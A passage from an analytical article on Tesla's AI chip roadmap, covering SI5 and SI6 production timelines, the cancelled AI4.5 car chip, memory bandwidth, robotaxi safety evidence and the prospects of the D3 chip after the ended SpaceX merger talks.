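| SI5 in volume | November 2025 | Mid-2027 | April 2027 or later |
| SI6 tape-out | March 2026 | December 2026 | Not known to have happened |
| SI6 in production | November 2025 | About a year after SI5 | No firm date from Tesla |
| Terafab test chip | October 2026 | May or June 2027 | Unchanged |
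| Terafab in volume | October 2026 | Third or fourth quarter of 2028 | Signs of delay reported |

Most of the SI5 dates come from a list that Electrek published on the day of the tape-out. The semiconductor site SemiWiki reported the move to the end of 2026 and noted that Tesla gave no reason for it.

In June 2024, Musk expected SI5 to be in cars within 18 months. Volume production in April 2027 would come 34 months after that forecast, and the chips have to be produced before they can go into cars. But the dates have become steadier. Tesla set its mid-2027 target more than a year ago, and the current dates are close to it on either side. Dates normally become steadier at this stage because design work can drag on indefinitely, whereas a factory's processing times are fairly predictable.

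#### Whose date is 2029 to 2030?

Tesla hasn't given a firm production date for SI6. 快科技 gives a range of 2029 to 2030 without attributing it to the slides, and ServerNews attributes the range to Tom's Hardware. The range may come from an older rule of thumb that Tesla replaces its main chip every three to four years. When the Samsung contract became public, 3DTested applied that rule, noted that Tesla expected to have SI5 in cars in 2027, and concluded that SI6 would arrive "in 2029 at the earliest".

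The 2028 date also comes from outside Tesla, but it is closer to what Musk has said. He called SI6 a "fast follow" to SI5 and set a nine-month cycle for each new chip. IT之家 added nine months to SI5's planned production in the second half of 2027 and arrived at the second half of 2028, though the sum actually gives April to September 2028.

Both dates could be right if Samsung starts making SI6 in 2028 and the chip doesn't reach cars until 2030. Tesla intends to use its new chips in robots and training clusters before it puts them in cars.

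### From tape-out to volume production

The durations below are rough figures for the industry, not Tesla's own.

| Step | What happens | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | A mask maker turns the design into a set of masks | 1 month |
| Fabrication | The foundry builds up the chip in dozens of patterned layers | 3 to 4 months |
| Packaging | The foundry or a specialist cuts out the chips, packages them and tests them | 1 month |
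| Bring-up | Engineers run software on the first chips and look for faults | 2 to 4 months |
| Qualification | Engineers run many chips hot for weeks to find early failures | 3 to 4 months |
| First production run | Wafers for sale pass through the factory | 3 to 4 months |

The steps add up to 13 to 18 months. A company can save some time by starting qualification during bring-up, or by ordering production wafers before testing is finished, at the risk of having to scrap them. This estimate is consistent with the 12 to 18 months in Ground News' *Tesla Finalizes AI5 Chip Design, Elon Musk Makes Bold Claim on Capability* (2026) and with TrendForce, which expected about a year for SI5.

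A serious fault requires a "re-spin", in which the company corrects the design and has new chips made. If engineers can fix the fault by changing only the upper wiring layers, the re-spin takes two or three months, because the foundry can keep half-finished wafers in stock. A fault in the transistors means starting again with new masks, which takes another five or six months.

SI5 may already have been through one such round. Musk showed a first sample in mid-April 2026, when he announced the tape-out, but a chip takes months to make after its design goes to the factory. If Tesla received the sample in March or early April, as Tom's Hardware assumed, the durations above imply that its design went to the factory in the autumn of 2025, or around the new year if the foundry gave it priority. EconoTimes calls the April tape-out "final", so the sample could be an earlier version that Tesla then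 corrected. That would make another re-spin less likely and April 2027 more believable.

### Can Tesla design a chip every nine months?

Tesla can release a new chip every nine months if it starts each one before the last is finished. A single chip takes longer than nine months to go from an idea to volume production, since the steps after tape-out alone take longer than that. If the whole process takes three years, Tesla would need to work on four chips at once.

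The plan for SI6 fits this schedule, since a tape-out in December 2026 would come eight months after SI5's. Tesla would then have met the schedule once, at least for the design.

Musk has a reasonable case for the pace. Tesla's chips have few kinds of blocks and only one customer, and SI6 keeps SI5's size and packaging style, so the engineers don't have to start from nothing. According to Mujtaba, the team also finished SI5 ahead of its latest schedule by 45 days, although it had to make design concessions to do so. Software may help too. Before tape-out, engineers spend much of their time on verification, simulating the design to find errors while they are cheap to fix. Futurum's *Is Tesla’s Multi-Foundry Strategy the Blueprint for Record AI Chip Volumes?* says it is worth watching whether generative AI tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, can shorten this phase.

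Sceptics can point to Tesla's record of about four years between chips, more than five times the interval Musk now wants. HW3 appeared in 2019 and HW4 in 2023, and SI5 is due in 2027. For SI5, the stage between Musk calling the design finished and the tape-out alone took nine months. Electrek argues that the plan looks even less credible when Samsung's process is late, because a faster design team can't make a foundry's yield rise sooner.

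A short cycle also leaves little time to learn from each chip. With tape-outs every nine months after April 2026, SI6 would go to the factory in January 2027, SI7 in October 2027 and SI8 in July 2028. The first SI5 chips, made from the April design, would come back around September 2026. By then most of SI6's design would be settled, with its tape-out four months away. If robots start using SI5 in the spring of 2027, Tesla will have a year's experience with them by the spring of 2028, and SI8 would be the first chip to benefit from it.

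Replacing chip designs quickly is also expensive. If each design costs $500 million and Tesla needs a million chips a year, the design cost comes to $667 per chip when Tesla replaces the design after nine months, compared with $125 when it keeps the design for four years. At the 18 million chips a year that the Samsung contract might supply, the nine-month figure falls to $37, which Tesla could easily afford. The fast cycle therefore depends on Tesla finding a use for enormous numbers of chips.

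The Samsung contract also seems long for such a short chip cycle. If SI6 enters production in early 2028 and Tesla does introduce a new chip every nine months, seven more generations will follow by the end of 2033. Either the contract can cover some of those successors, or Tesla expects to keep making SI6 for years. Continuing to make SI6 would be sensible, because a company that sells robots and cars needs a steady supply of the same part and must retest its software whenever the chip changes.

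Tesla could probably keep to nine months for modest revisions, such as the step from SI6 to AI6.5, but a new generation with new memory and double the performance would be hard to finish that quickly. If SI6 tapes out in December 2026, volume production could begin between December 2027 and June 2028. A tape-out three months late and one full re-spin would add eight or nine months, moving the start to between August 2028 and March 2029. The later range is the better guess, given Samsung's trouble with its 2 nm process and Tesla's history with SI5.

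## Which machines will get the chips?

SI5 will go first to Optimus robots and Tesla's training clusters, while Tesla's cars stay on SI4 for a few more years. Tesla reportedly cancelled AI4.5, the planned upgrade for cars, at the start of December 2026, and hasn't decided how to adapt SI5 or SI6 to replace it. SI4 already drives robotaxis without a supervising driver in eight cities, but there is too little evidence yet to support Musk's claim that it can be ten times as safe as a human. D3 has no confirmed user. SpaceX might have been an obvious user after a merger, but the merger talks ended on 7 December.

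### Robots first, cars later

In August, Lee still described SI5 as a chip for both cars and robots. On 22 November, the owner of an HW3 car asked on X whether to wait for SI5 before buying a new Tesla. Musk replied that SI5 was going to Optimus and that cars would stay on SI4, which was "enough to solve superhuman driving". At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, according to IT之家, Musk said that SI4's manufacturing process was getting old and that Tesla would gradually move its cars to SI5 in a few years. Faisal's conclusion that SI5 wasn't coming to cars at all was therefore too strong.

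| Machine | Chip today | Next chip | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus | Probably SI4 or early SI5 samples | SI5, then SI6 | Stated by Musk |
| New cars | SI4 | SI5 in a few years | Stated by Musk; version undecided |
| Older cars | HW3 | None announced | No retrofit date known |
| Training clusters | Mostly Nvidia chips | SI5, then SI6 | Stated by Musk |
| SpaceX satellites | Nvidia's Rubin planned for 2027 | Possibly D3 | No order known |

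The entry for today's Optimus is an inference. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that Tesla is already building robots on its large production line in Fremont, California, but SI5 won't reach volume production until the second quarter of 2027. Tesla therefore needs another chip, or SI5 samples, for the robots it builds before then. It expects to mass-produce Optimus from around the end of 2027, and to deliver the first ones to outside customers for dangerous and repetitive industrial work.

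Supply is a good reason to put robots first. Building a million robots a year with one SI5 each would take a million chips and 96 million GB of memory. Tesla sells about 1.6 million cars a year, and each car computer has two chips. Putting SI5 chips in all those cars would take 3.2 million chips and 307 million GB of memory, six times what the cars use now. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports Musk's argument that today's suppliers can't make enough chips even for Optimus.

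### What each machine needs

The figures below are typical values and examples, except for Micron's forecast of a robot's memory.

| | Robot | Car | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Small battery, so every watt shortens the shift | Large battery, but the chip reduces range | Limited by cooling and the grid |
| Memory | Over 200 GB, in Micron's forecast | 32 GB in today's computer | 160 GB to train a network of 10 billion weights, plus intermediate results |
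| Response time | A few milliseconds for balance, seconds for planning | Under a tenth of a second | No deadline for a single step |
| If a chip fails | The robot may fall on someone | The car must still steer and brake | The training run restarts from a saved state |

Power is the tightest limit for a robot. Tesla's 2022 Optimus prototype had a 2.3 kWh battery, which would last 4.6 hours if the motors drew 500 watts. Adding an SI5 running at 250 watts would cut this to about three hours, and at 800 watts to less than two.

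A robot also has to see, plan, control dozens of joints and talk to people at the same time, so Teslarati expects it to need more computing power and memory than a car, IT之家 reports. Micron's forecast also includes several terabytes of flash storage, according to HardverFokusz.hu. But a robot can move slowly while it computes, whereas a car at 70 miles an hour covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second, so its driving network always has to be fast.

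Training has almost the opposite requirements. The operator wants as many results per day as possible from thousands of chips, and nobody is waiting for any single result. This requires very fast memory and links between chips, which would make a robot more expensive without helping it walk.

SI5 is therefore a compromise: it has more memory and probably uses more power than a car needs, and its memory is slow for a training chip. It may still be worthwhile, because designing one chip costs less than designing three, and Tesla's machines share some software. 网通社's *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15* (2026) reports that cars, robotaxis and Optimus now use the same vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a description of the surroundings. Tesla can also use chips that the robot factory doesn't need yet in its training clusters.

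### The short life of AI4.5

AI4.5 was a modest upgrade. Musk announced it on Tesla's first-quarter earnings call on 22 April 2026 and said production would start in mid-2027. According to *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD* (刘, 2026), each chip was to have 32 GB of memory instead of 16 GB, but only about 10 per cent more compute and bandwidth. On 22 November Musk cut the memory to 24 GB.

Ten days later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Musk had abandoned the chip, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*, the reported cause was that the chip couldn't move data fast enough after Tesla switched to low-power LPDDR5X memory to save energy.

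The November cut may have made the bandwidth problem worse if Tesla saved memory by removing a package. By SemiAnalysis' count, SI4 reads 224 GB per second from its graphics memory, so AI4.5 needed about 246. A typical 64-wire LPDDR5X package delivers 68 GB per second. Four packages of 8 GB would hold 32 GB and deliver 272 GB per second, enough to meet the target. Three would hold 24 GB and deliver only 204 GB per second, less than SI4, the chip AI4.5 was meant to improve on. Tesla could also have reached 24 GB with four packages of 6 GB each, which would have kept the bandwidth at 272 GB per second.

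The bandwidth target for AI4.5 may have been much higher. According to 刘, Musk said in April that HW3 has an eighth of SI4's bandwidth. Tesla rated HW3's memory at 68 GB per second in 2019, which would put SI4 at 544 GB per second, more than twice SemiAnalysis' figure. AI4.5 would then have needed almost 600 GB per second, or nine LPDDR5X packages. That many packages would have made it hard to keep the memory small and cheap.

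Tesla hasn't confirmed the cancellation. It didn't immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Faisal, and its Chinese office hadn't answered 刘 by publication. The report is still probably right, because Musk had mentioned bandwidth limits in November, and the day after the report he named SI5, SI6 and SI7 as future car chips. He was still adjusting AI4.5's memory ten days earlier, but that is weak evidence against the report, since he had also dropped Dojo 2 about two weeks after promising it for 2026.

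Canceling AI4.5 deprives Tesla's cars of little processing speed, because the chip would have been only slightly faster than SI4. The loss of memory may matter more as neural networks grow. The larger problem is timing, since Tesla now has no chip planned for cars between SI4 and one designed for robots.

### Putting SI5 or SI6 in a car

Tesla's engineers are considering simpler, lower-power versions of SI5 and SI6 because the current designs draw enough power to reduce a car's range, according to Faisal. Tesla hasn't chosen between the two chips or decided what to change.

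The loss of range depends on speed. The table assumes a car that uses 250 watt-hours per mile, which is 15 kW at 60 miles an hour and 5 kW at 20. It shows how much two SI5s would reduce the car's range, ignoring the power that the present computer already uses.

| Power of two SI5s | Range lost at 60 mph | Range lost at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 500 watts | 3 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1,600 watts | 10 per cent | 24 per cent |

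The effect would be greatest in a robotaxi, because it spends all day in slow city traffic. For comparison, Tesla said in 2019 that the whole HW3 computer used 72 watts.

The easiest remedy is to run SI5 more slowly. By the earlier rule of thumb, a chip that runs 20 per cent slower uses about half the power. At that speed, SI5 would still have 6.4 to 8 times SI4's raw compute. Tesla could also use fewer memory packages, but each one removed would reduce bandwidth. A smaller chip would save more power and silicon, but it would need a new layout, new masks and another 13 to 18 months from tape-out to volume production. If Tesla started now and the design took a year, it would arrive in 2029 at the earliest, which would fit Musk's "few years".

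Cars also have stricter safety requirements, so Tesla may have to add safeguards, according to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026). The report doesn't specify them, but some are standard in the industry. A car chip has to start at 40 degrees below zero, survive the heat of a car parked in the sun, and last for well over a decade. It also has to detect its own faults. One common method is to run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results at every step, which reveals a fault before the car acts on it. Adding such circuits to a finished chip means changing the design.

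With two chips, one can also take over if the other fails, provided that each can at least bring the car to a safe stop on its own. A single SI5 would have five times the raw compute of today's two SI4s and use less power than a pair, but the car would have no backup chip.

### What SI4 costs, and who is left with HW3

Tesla will have to keep buying SI4 computers while memory and storage prices are high. Musk said in November that the higher prices had doubled SI4's manufacturing cost, EconoTimes reported. He presumably meant the cost of the whole computer, since memory and storage are separate from the chip on the circuit board. Staying with SI4 at least limits the added cost, since two AI4.5 chips would have needed 48 GB of memory per car instead of 32.

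The higher cost also affects owners of HW3 cars. Tesla announced in 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and in 2019 it introduced HW3 as the computer that would deliver it. Some owners later paid as much as $15,000 for the software. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla would have to replace the computer for HW3 owners who had bought the software. In April 2026 he said again that HW3 couldn't drive unsupervised, this time citing its memory bandwidth.

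Tesla's latest software shows how large that obstacle is. According to 网通社, its network grew from about 1 billion parameters to about 10 billion in version 15 (v15), which Tesla released in November. At eight bits each, those parameters take up 10 GB. An HW3 chip, reading 68 GB per second, would need 147 milliseconds to read them once, if they fitted in its memory. A car on a motorway would travel more than 4 metres in that time. SI4 would need 18 to 45 milliseconds, depending on which bandwidth figure is right, and its two chips could share the work.

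HW3 owners have instead been getting V14 Lite, a reduced version of the previous software, since June. Replacing their computers would be fairer, but the cost has risen with memory prices. If the cost of each replacement rose from $1,000 to $2,000, Tesla would have to spend $2 billion instead of $1 billion to replace a million computers. The higher cost gives Tesla a reason to wait, and as the cars get older, fewer owners remain to claim a replacement.

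SI4 owners could end up in a similar position. Musk didn't say at the shareholder meeting whether they will be able to upgrade when new cars switch to SI5. Tesla has not admitted that an upgrade is needed, because Musk maintains that SI4 is enough.

### Is SI4 enough?

Musk told shareholders he was "very confident" that SI4 would become ten times as safe as a human driver, and eventually perhaps a hundred times. The best evidence comes from Tesla's robotaxis, which run the same software as v15 cars. 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that they had covered 10 million driverless miles in eight cities in Texas and Florida by December. Tesla counted no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists from 22 January to 18 October.

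American drivers have roughly one injury crash per 2 million miles, or about five in 10 million. If crashes happen at random, an average driver would have less than a 1 per cent chance of driving that far without one. But the robotaxis drove some of the 10 million miles after 18 October. If they had driven only half by then, the chance would be 8 per cent. Musk said at the meeting that he knew of "zero injuries" so far, which would cover the later miles too, although Modern Robotics points out that none of these figures has been independently audited.

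This is good evidence that the robotaxis are at least about as safe as an average driver where they operate, but it isn't enough to show that they are ten times as safe. At that level they would have one injury crash per 20 million miles, and Tesla would need about 60 million miles without one to be 95 per cent sure of it. Deaths are rarer, at about one per 80 million miles for American drivers, so 10 million miles are far too few to estimate the robotaxis' death rate.

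The comparison also favours the robotaxis in some ways. Tesla chooses the cities, and Texas and Florida have little snow. Its staff move stuck vehicles remotely, according to Modern Robotics, and the software that would let a private owner free a stuck Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, isn't finished. But crashes are more frequent per mile in cities than on motorways, so the national average may understate how often human drivers crash in cities.

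There is less evidence for privately owned cars, whose drivers still have to supervise. Tesla claims that v15 needs 25 times fewer critical interventions, in which the driver has to prevent something dangerous, but Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, notes that Tesla gives no baseline. Electrek estimates about 50,000 miles between such interventions, according to Faisal (2026) in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*. At that rate, v15 without a driver would be as safe as the average human if one in 40 of these situations led to an injury, and ten times as safe if only one in 400 did, but nobody outside Tesla knows the real proportion.

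财闻 also reports that, according to Tesla, cars using its driver assistance have one ninth as many major accidents as the US average. The figure measures the software and an attentive driver together, so it can't show what SI4 does alone.

The SI4 chip may have some room left. Musk said that the driving software runs on it about ten times as efficiently as in early 2025, and that whenever he thought the chip had reached its limit, his engineers doubled its performance again. According to 网通社, Tesla Reality View, a v15 feature that shows the driver a live picture of the surroundings, uses half of one accelerator. A car has six, so Tesla can spare a twelfth of them for a display. But Olivier (2026) warns in *Tesla : malgré des puces à bout de souffle* that the computing capacity of existing cars can't be stretched forever.

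The best reason to doubt that SI4 is sufficient is that Tesla once thought the same of HW3. Unlike HW3, SI4 has already driven a commercial fleet without supervision. But a chip that is sufficient for selected cities may not be sufficient for every road and every kind of weather. Musk also has a reason to be optimistic, since he has no better chip to offer car buyers.

### Who would use D3?

SpaceX is the most likely main user of D3 if Tesla builds it for orbit, but SpaceX has no known obligation to buy the chip. On the ground, Tesla could use D3 to train networks for cars and robots, and SpaceX could use it in data centres for SpaceXAI's language models, which need fast memory more than Tesla's driving software does.

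Deciding which machines get the chips would have been simpler if Tesla and SpaceX had merged. Musk said in October that the companies were exploring a merger, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge*. Each company asked a special board committee to examine closer ties. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders on 3 December that the talks were "making progress". Four days later both companies announced that they had failed to agree, and Tesla cited valuation as one reason. Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026) reports that both committees have dissolved and that SpaceX will continue with its "stand-alone strategy".

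If Tesla and SpaceX had merged, the chip team could have supplied D3 to the satellite factory at cost. Now Tesla has to sell it to SpaceX at a price both accept. If Tesla can make a D3 for $15,000 and SpaceX would otherwise pay $35,000 for an equivalent Nvidia chip, any price in between benefits both. With 72 chips per satellite, the $20,000 difference would give them $1.44 million to divide per satellite. Musk runs both companies, but they have different shareholders, who could object if he favoured either side.

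SpaceX could also stay with Nvidia, as Musk said in August that it would. Tesla would then have to recover D3's design cost from its own training clusters, and in the earlier example it needed 50,000 chips to break even. If SpaceX used D3 instead, about 700 satellites would take that many chips, and SpaceX would need more than ten times as many satellites to meet its goal of 1 GW a year.

The end of the merger talks doesn't rule out such an order, because the companies already cooperate on Terafab. But they will have to settle by contract who pays for the factory and who gets which chips. According to Faisal, Tesla is talking to Intel about having its chips made directly on Intel's 14A process in case Terafab runs late. Tesla would be wise to get a firm order from SpaceX before it pays to finish D3, since a training chip designed for orbit would be hard to sell to anyone else.
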